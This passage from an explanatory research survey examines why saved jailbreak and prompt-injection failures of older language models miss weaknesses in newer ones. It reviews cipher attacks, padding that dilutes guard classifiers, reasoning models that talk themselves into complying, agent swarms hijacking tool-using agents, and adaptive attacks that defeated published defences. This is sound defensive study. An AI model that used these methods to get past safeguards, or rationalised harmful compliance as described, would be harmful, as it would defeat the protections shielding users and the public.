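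The new methods that went unnoticed mostly resembled a known one. The correlation between a method's distance from the nearest known method and its detection rate was 0.98. A guard has a better chance of recognising an attack that resembles its training data, so these misses are less worrying than they might seem. But resemblance inside the chatbot doesn't guarantee that the guard will detect the attack.

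The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on the old Llama 2 7B Chat to see whether the alarm would add protection. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. With MTK as the guard, the system intercepted 39.7% of successful attacks without the alarm, 47.1% with the ten-prompt version and 49.7% with the cumulative one. The gains were similar with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which intercepted 30.4% on its own. These figures assume that the stricter review always stops the attack.

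The streams also contained only attacks, mostly in long runs of a single method. On a real service, harmless prompts would arrive in between, and something would first have to pick out the attacks. If the existing guard did this, the attacks it missed would never reach the alarm.

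## Failures that appear only in newer models

Because an earlier model's record includes only failures it was capable of, it lacks attacks written in a code the model couldn't read or aimed at tools it didn't have. For a disguised request, the attack success rate is roughly a product:

attack success rate = comprehension × compliance

An attack that disguises a request succeeds only if the model understands the request and then carries it out. A model that understands 5% of encoded requests can therefore carry out at most 5% of them. If its successor understands all of them and complies with the same share of those it understands, attacks will succeed twenty times as often, and the developer will have almost no failures from the older model to train on.

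### Encoded requests

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. A language model first learns from an enormous range of text and then receives safety training on a much narrower set of examples, so its abilities may extend to unusual kinds of input that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from competing objectives, in which an attack pits a model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe, as many role-play jailbreaks do.

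Wei et al. (2023) tested GPT-4 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. They read every reply and labelled it compliance, refusal or unclear, using "unclear" when the model had misunderstood the request or gone off topic.

| Attack | Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
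| Encoded request | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Popular role-play jailbreak | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play jailbreak | GPT-4 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with one encoded request and GPT-4 with eleven. A developer who saved GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures would have had many role-play examples but almost no encoded ones. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only two of the encoded requests and failed to understand the other 29. It complied with one of the three it understood, about the same proportion as GPT-4, though three cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

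Claude v1.3, the third model in the study, refused almost all of the popular role-play jailbreaks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. However, it still complied with 38% of the encoded requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they called safety-capability parity. For instance, a guard classifier that can't read an encoding can't flag a harmful request written in it. They also found that GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of requests in another simple cipher, and predicted that GPT-5 might be able to read it.

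These models are long obsolete, but newer ones have continued to gain weaknesses along with abilities. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one class of cipher attack produced only gibberish with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 but became possible with Gemini 3 and the GPT-5 series.

At Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how well Claude models of different strengths can work through a disguise. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks and calculated the share of accuracy that each model lost:

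relative loss = (accuracy on plain questions − accuracy on disguised questions) / accuracy on plain questions

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1%, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. In transcripts from three of the models, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The test doesn't measure how often the models refuse, so it gives no evidence that Opus is easier to jailbreak. But a developer who had seen only Haiku's garbled answers might well have dismissed a cipher that would be dangerous on Opus.

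Whether a jailbreak works may depend on the model's comprehension even when the request is in ordinary language. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as verse. This raised the share of unsafe replies from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5, but only from 0.8% to 1.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The researchers suggest that small models may not understand what a figurative request means.

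Their results can't confirm this, because they labelled replies only as safe or unsafe and didn't record misunderstandings separately. There are also exceptions. Three sizes of Gemini 2.5 all gave unsafe replies to about two thirds of the verse requests, and OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse than the larger gpt-oss-120b (23% versus 9%). The developer mattered much more than the model's size, with averages ranging from 5% for Anthropic to 72% for DeepSeek. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) later found that no single poetic device was necessary or sufficient for the attack, so metaphor alone probably isn't the explanation.

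### Longer inputs and new tools

An attack that needs a hundred pages of text can't work on a model that can take in only a few pages at once. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that attacks built from many examples can work better as attackers add more, and that length may matter even when the extra text is meaningless. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that surrounding a harmful request with harmless text sharply reduces refusals. The effect is hard to predict for a given model. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested agents, some models refused much more often after a certain amount of padding.

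Guard classifiers can also fail on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) found that as inputs grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe content that guards detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Most of the loss came from dilution. Padding a harmful passage with harmless text cut detection from 76% to 25%. Filling the same space with copies of the harmful passage gave detection about 42 points higher at 32,000 tokens than harmless padding did. A guard trained on short chatbot prompts has had little chance to learn to find one harmful paragraph in a long document.

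Tools create another gap, because failures collected from text-only chatbots include no harmful actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without tools. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. With tools, every model made unsafe tool calls for a substantial share of the requests it had refused in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making tools available lowered refusal rates, and that requiring the model to act through the tools lowered them further.

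Old refusal data may still help with tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes training models on plain-text refusals with no tool calls. Afterwards, the share of harmful requests for which the model called a tool fell by 19.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 61.5 for Mistral Nemo 12B. These results come from only one training run per model, and the same method gave inconclusive results on other models, so a developer can't count on the old data to cover tool use.

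### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

The ability to reason at length can cause a failure that requires no attacker. Developers often make reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by training an ordinary chat model further on mathematics or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared several open reasoning models with the models they came from. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each final answer from 1 to 5, and they counted any score of 2 or more as a successful attack. This is a low threshold, since a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail scores 2.

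The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. In many cases, the reasoning model noted that the request was harmful and then found an excuse to comply, for example by assuming that the user was testing security or writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. At least one such excuse appeared in the reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so other causes must account for the rest.

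The models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether each request was safe, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. A developer couldn't have found the problem by screening the new training data. One affected family of models was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases in them.

To test whether the excuses themselves do harm, the researchers took 102 hand-labelled responses and had the model rewrite each excuse until it was no longer an excuse. They then compared the model's internal activity after the original sentence and after the replacement. The original excuses increased a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed each measure by 0.2 or less.

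A record of the original model's failures on these requests would contain at most 15 cases and none of the long reasoning in which the new failure occurs. Fixing this failure takes little data. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1, the publicly available safety dataset, to the 1,000 reasoning examples and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model from the same starting point.

| Requests | Attack success, no safety examples | Attack success, 50 safety examples |
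|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| The same requests in the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The model's scores in science and mathematics didn't suffer. The protection extended well beyond the plain harmful requests in the safety examples, but about a fifth of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked. Adding more of the same data would probably not fix this. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks only from 24.6% to 21.4%. The repaired 7-billion-parameter model also continued to make excuses in about 37% of the cases where its final answer was safe, which a developer who checked only the answers wouldn't see.

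Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently found the same kind of failure. They studied 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and attributed nearly 80% of the unsafe replies they analysed to self-jailbreaking, with a figure of 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's partly because Mao and colleagues included cases where the model decided a warning was enough and then answered. Such cases made up 57% of DeepSeek-R1's self-jailbreaks. Without them, its share falls to about 40%, within Yong and Bach's range.

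Mao and colleagues had each model rewrite the part of its reasoning that justified complying and keep the part that identified the danger, then trained the model on the result. On Qwen3-32B, this cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 35.2% to 3.2%, while the average score on four reasoning tests fell by less than a point. Training the same model on STAR-1 left attack success at 16.8% and lowered the reasoning average by almost nine points. As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a model on its own corrected answers harmed its performance less than training it on another model's answers.

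### Four generations of Gemma

New abilities explain some of the gaps in records of older models' failures, but a new model also differs from its predecessor in its data, design and safety training. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested how attacks carry over between four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released from 2024 to 2026.

Mitra used an evolutionary search program, MAP-Elites, to find attacks on each model. The program kept a grid of 288 cells, each for one combination of attack strategy, text encoding and category of harm. Starting from 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, it altered and combined attacks over 200 rounds and stored the best one found for each cell. An attack succeeded if another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different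 random seeds, then replayed each finished set of attacks on the other three generations.

The table gives attack success rates from the corrected version of November 2026. "Evolved" attacks are those the program developed against that same model.

| Model | Plain requests | Evolved attacks, all categories | Evolved attacks, cybercrime | Evolved attacks, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
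| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the least vulnerable of all. Their main weaknesses also changed between versions. A developer who had built safety data from Gemma 1's failures would have collected many examples of cybercrime but few of misinformation, which became a major weakness in Gemma 3 and was still the largest in Gemma 4.

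When Mitra replayed the attacks on other model generations, they succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The success rate was lowest on Gemma 4, at 1.4% to 2.8%.

Gemma 3 scored worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs per model are too few to establish the ranking firmly. Even if two models performed equally well, all three results for one would be higher than all three for the other 10% of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate them completely. Gemma 2's own results also ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%.

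The judge is another weak point. Mitra had the larger Llama 3.1 70B check 52 high-scoring replies, and it confirmed 34 of the 46 (74%) that the small judge had called harmful. The two models agreed poorly on harm overall (a kappa of 0.15), although kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases have the same label.

Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 became more vulnerable because it was the first generation to handle images, but he had no access to the training details and can't rule out other changes. The models also differed in size. *JailBound* (2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter model in its Gemma series was easier to attack than both smaller and larger ones, so Gemma 3 might have been less vulnerable at another size.

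The study covers only one model family, but others have improved unevenly too. In the prompt-injection tests of *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5 nano. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that the security of model-written code got worse at a middle version in three families, which a comparison of only the first and latest versions would have missed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared agents from nine product lines with their predecessors and found that misconduct fell in five and rose in four.

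### Replies that are neither refusals nor harmful

Mitra's first version counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, replayed attacks succeeded 44% to 46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. When he also required the reply to be harmful, the rates fell to 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4. Across all the replays, the old measure inflated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, but it inflated the success of attacks on the model they were evolved against by a factor of only 2 to 3.

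Almost half of the replayed attacks appeared to work on Gemma 3, but the judge found most of the replies to those attacks harmless. The mistake could have led a developer to conclude wrongly that Google's earlier fixes were superficial.

Wei and colleagues avoided this confusion by labeling unclear replies separately. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* also found cases where longer inputs produced more non-refusals but no more successful attacks. A developer who saves every non-refusal as a failure will also add harmless replies to the training set.

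### What it means when an old attack fails

The other generations' attacks succeeded against Gemma 3 only about 5% of the time, so testing with those alone would have hidden most of its weaknesses. Stored injections similarly made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was. Gemma 4 looked safest in both tests, but replayed attacks understated its weaknesses too. Those from Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for new attacks.

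Fixes to the old weaknesses could also explain low transfer. Gemma 4 refused the replayed attacks much more often than Gemma 1 or Gemma 3 did, which suggests a real improvement. But attacks from later generations rarely worked on Gemma 1 either, and developers couldn't have fixed Gemma 1 against attacks that didn't yet exist. Some of the low transfer must therefore have another cause.

One likely cause is that the search tailors each attack closely to its target model. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the plain requests, a higher rate than for attacks evolved on other generations. Rewording a request to get past one model may therefore make it less effective against another than the plain request, though the plain requests and the evolved attacks contained different mixes of harm.

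The way Mitra calculated transfer also lowers the figures. He replayed the whole grid, including attacks that had never worked on the original model. Only 33.7% of the attacks in Gemma 3's grids worked on Gemma 3 itself. If all the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 4 came from that group, then the share of working attacks that carried over was:

2.4% / 33.7% ≈ 7%

That is still low, but about three times the reported rate.

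Chance differences between models can also reduce transfer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 one-billion-parameter models. Some had the same training data and safety training and differed only in the random seed for pretraining, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. For each model, the researchers found the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates. Two models from different pretraining runs shared the same most effective template only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for two models from the same pretraining run that differed only in the order of later training examples.

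An attack can therefore stop outperforming others even if no one has fixed the weakness it exploits. But chance probably doesn't explain all of Gemma's low transfer. In one test, 61% of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten did equally well against a model from a new pretraining run on the same data. These figures count non-refusals, so they aren't directly comparable with Mitra's main results, and larger models may behave differently.

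Some old attacks do work well on other models, depending on which model they first defeated. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. A developer with limited room in a training or test set should therefore prioritize attacks that beat its most robust model. That model may not be its newest or most capable, since robustness in the competition depended more on model family and training method than on general ability.

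## Attackers stronger than those who supplied the data

A record of old failures also reflects the abilities of the people or programs that found them. A later attacker may be more capable, may study the defence and adapt its methods to it, or may hold back a working attack until a better model makes it more valuable. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of attacker in experiments, but the argument that attackers may wait still rests on a simple theoretical model.

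### Six hundred pairs of attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how attack success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target. Both were language models, so the same benchmark could score them. The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, because a model that refuses to red-team would look like a weak attacker. The 29 targets included closed models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there were more than 600 attacker-target pairs in all.

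Each attacker used four published methods that imitate human red-teamers, such as persuasion and gradual escalation over a conversation. It had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack succeeded if a separate judge model rated any of the replies harmful. The attack success rate for each attacker-target pair is the share of requests on which the attacker's best method succeeded.

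An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For most targets, the highest success rate any attacker reached fell as the target's own score rose. It fell slowly until the target's score passed the best attacker's, about 62%, and quickly after that.

To describe this, Panfilov's team converted every percentage p into log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%:

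logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score)

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. The researchers fitted k and b separately for each target. The slope k describes how strongly success responds to the gap, and b describes how vulnerable the target is to an attacker with the same score. The median line across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives these success rates:

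| Target's score | Attacker scoring 62% | Attacker scoring 89.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 95% |
| 62% | 31% | 89% |
| 85% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 11% |

Each row shows how a model already in use holds up as better attackers become available. Against a target scoring 85%, the weaker attacker succeeds on one request in twenty, while the stronger one succeeds on about half against the same target. Each column shows why a fixed team of testers finds fewer and fewer failures as models improve.

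### The forecast for human testers

The right-hand column of the table uses 89.8%, the score Panfilov and colleagues assumed for a human red-teamer. They forecast that human attacks will become less effective as models pass that level. But no people took part in the experiment, and the researchers note that a person who finds an exploit on one request can reuse it on the next, which the four methods don't do. Stronger attack methods also shifted the curve, so a new method could postpone the decline.

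The benchmark is another weakness in the forecast. A rise in score from 90% to 95% changes the log-odds by about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, so a few badly written questions could substantially change the forecast for the high-scoring models it is about.

Across 25 of the 29 targets, the target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate reached against it. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family also matched results on closed reasoning models that were not used to fit it. Those models were all stronger than every attacker, so they test only the low end of the curve.

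The other four targets were Llama 2 in three sizes and Llama 3 8B, the earliest Llama models in the study. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it too quick to refuse, sometimes even when questions were harmless, and that Llama 3 8B was probably trained on adversarial examples. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Developers can therefore make a model much more robust than you would expect from its general ability, though doing so made Llama 2 somewhat less useful.

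Other evidence suggests that a target's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported that benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement in some models to engineering effort, not intelligence. Both results could hold if developers who build more capable models often, but not always, spend more on safeguards. The finding that better models make better attackers doesn't depend on whether a target's ability predicts its resistance.

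### Reasoning models that need only instructions

The four methods in that study pair the attacking model with a search procedure or a set of examples. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) removed nearly all of that in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models a page of instructions, including a harmful goal and a list of familiar tactics, and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine widely used models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded.

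The researchers used 70 harmful requests, and three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. An attack counted as a success only if it earned a 5, which required detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The researchers report an overall success rate of 97.14%.

That figure is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a maximum-score reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If each pairing had succeeded independently only 10% of the time, at least one would still have succeeded on about 98% of requests:

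1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98%

The results for individual models are more informative, although they also count a request as a success if any pairing involving that model succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded as an attacker on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-score reply to 90% of requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%.

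Qwen3 235B, though a large reasoning model, was a poor attacker because it often told the target which tactics it was about to use, or abandoned its role and began to defend against the attack. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a maximum-score reply to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations clearly mattered. But the direct test used one message, while the attackers had ten turns, and no ordinary chat model served as an attacker for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of persistence.

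The attackers mostly used the tactics in their instructions and invented few of their own. They flattered the target in 85% of their messages and claimed an educational purpose in 69%. Developers had known about such tactics for years, yet most of these targets still gave way when a program applied them persistently. Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models can break the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results partly support this warning, since the best attackers needed no skilled operator, but Claude 4 Sonnet's resistance shows that developers could have prevented this outcome with the methods of 2025.

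### When weak testers find nothing

In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind) updated the comparison and applied it to prompt injection. The team built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools to do a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could add text to the result of the last tool call, and succeeded if the agent's next step was a particular unrelated action with almost exactly the right details.

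Most of the actions were harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose them so that a model couldn't pass merely by recognizing that an action was dangerous. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source, and a model that fails it might still refuse to send out a password.

Each attack used 16 copies of the attacking model in eight teams. The copies could test injections on the target, see which had come closest to succeeding, and leave notes for one another. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the paper's resistance figures. Each rate is the share of the 100 scenarios that the attackers broke within 150 queries to the target.

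| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

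The three Flash attackers found no failures at all in Gemini 4 Argon. With no successes in 100 scenarios, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 3%:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

When Argon itself attacked, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 when allowed up to 320. The calculation was correct, but it applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. A developer who had tested Argon with only the Flash models as attackers would have found no successful attacks and had no examples to train on.

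Even the 0% results depended on the test conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of the scenarios when it could read Argon's private reasoning. In another set of runs with the reasoning hidden, Gemini broke about 1%, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3%.

Models that had looked fairly safe also failed more often against stronger attackers. An attacker of the same generation as Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded against it in about a fifth of scenarios, while Argon succeeded in more than two thirds. Almost every attacker succeeded against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although both do well on general benchmarks, which again suggests that a capable model isn't necessarily resistant to attack.

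Kurakin and colleagues examined why Argon was the better attacker. Its copies checked the shared results more often and gathered around promising approaches sooner. It was also better at making the unrelated action look like a necessary part of the user's task. It scored 87% on a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the next best of the five attackers scored 54%. The researchers think skill in injection correlates with skill in hacking, but the data can't establish that because one model is so far ahead of the other four. Panfilov's team had found that success at jailbreaking correlated more closely with scores in social science than with scores in science and engineering, so persuading a chatbot and hijacking an agent may require different skills.

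### Attackers who study the defence

An attacker that can adapt to the defence doesn't have to be more capable than those who supplied the training data. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, observes the result and revises. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried this on 12 published defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers argue that those figures came from using stored attacks or general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence.

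They used four kinds of attack and chose the one they thought most promising for each defence. The first follows the model's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect its output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack works. The third is a search program that keeps the best attacks found so far and has a language model vary them. The fourth used human attackers, in a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the best automated result for each defence. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives a harmful reply on HarmBench. For most of the injection defences, an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

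| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on existing jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on existing injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on existing injections | 96% |
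| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Attacker's task done with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant defences here because their developers built them from adversarial examples, hoping the protection would extend to unseen attacks. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the injections stored in the AgentDojo benchmark, and the search program raised that rate to 96% in the same setting. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request. The attacker's goal against StruQ was easier, since it only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, but StruQ's developers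 had chosen that test themselves.

Most of the successful attacks on these three defences were written to look like instructions from the system that runs the model. This suggests a specific gap in the training data, which a developer could fill by adding examples of such attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They compare the three defences with early attempts to protect image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed as soon as attackers made new ones. The methods that worked generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training, and even these protected the classifier only against the kind of attack used in training. The results for Gemini 2.5 are consistent with this account, since the model was still vulnerable to attacks adapted to it after training on older ones.

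The detectors failed for a slightly different reason. Many of the injections they missed read like ordinary notes about company policy or file handling, and a detector that flagged all such text would block a lot of legitimate work. The attacker could also see each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service would normally hide. The human competitors got less feedback and still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors.

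In this study, the human participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the search program succeeded in 69%. This compares a group's combined results with one program's, so it doesn't contradict the forecast that an individual tester will find less as models improve. Kurakin and colleagues wrote a year later that human red-teaming of the newest models may be close to exhausted, because injections from a large public competition now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But that figure comes from replaying old attacks, which can understate a new model's weaknesses.

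### The attacker's own records

Attackers, like developers, can learn from attacks that have already worked. Kurakin's team gave some of their attackers a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model and others an empty list. They also let some attackers add to the list during the test. The target was Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same limit of 150 queries.

| Strategy list | Success of Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker | Success of Gemini 4 Argon as attacker |
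|---|---|---|
| Empty throughout | 9% | 65% |
| Strategies from an older model, never updated | 27% | 66% |
| Empty at first, updated after each success | 39% | 95% |

The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which could apparently work out equivalents for itself. Old attack data evidently becomes less useful as an attacker improves. Both attackers did best with a list of strategies built on the current target. Most of the other results in the study used the fixed list from the older model, so they may understate what Argon can do.

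### What an attack costs

Nasr's team says it aimed to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They gave the attackers ample computing power, as security researchers usually do, so that no defence would look strong just because the attackers lacked resources. One objection is that real attackers have limited resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, on the grounds that each query costs money and repeated suspicious ones may get the attacker noticed.

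A model that complies at the first attempt and one that complies at the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, although the second takes ten times the work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the computation an attacker needs before half of the harmful requests succeed. It argues that developers should try to make attacks require too much computation to be worthwhile, instead of hoping to stop them all.

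Their measurements show that an overall success rate can hide large differences between attacks. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models multiplied the cost of a gradient attack by 20, but the cost of trying ready-made jailbreak templates by only 2.8. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B raised the cost of two attacks, but a gradient attack then succeeded on 67% of requests, up from 36%. An attacker can choose the cheapest method that works, so the developer has to raise the lowest cost, not the average.

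These were small open models, and all the attacks took little compute. Even the gradient attack took roughly one to three minutes on a single graphics processor for each harmful request. Multiplying so little compute by 20 still leaves an amount that most attackers could ignore, so the argument needs evidence from leading systems.

Some of those systems have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and found that the second took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Davies reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's testers got past the safeguards on every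 system they tested.

A more recent survey, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), estimated the cost of the attacks. It tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. Three automated checks had to agree that a reply was harmful, relevant and detailed.

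| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. Knowing which old techniques tend to work was enough to make rare successes routine. The researchers adapted the techniques instead of copying public prompts because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording.

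A universal jailbreak is also cheap to reuse. An attacker who spends $278 finding one and uses it for 1,000 harmful requests has spent about 28 cents per request on the search. If the attacker shares it, the next person pays nothing. A high cost per jailbreak therefore deters attackers more when each request needs its own jailbreak than when one jailbreak works for a whole subject.

The blank results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same limitation as the Flash models' zeros against Argon. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not programs that revise an attack in response to the target. They describe such programs as particularly effective on the most robust models but much more expensive. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

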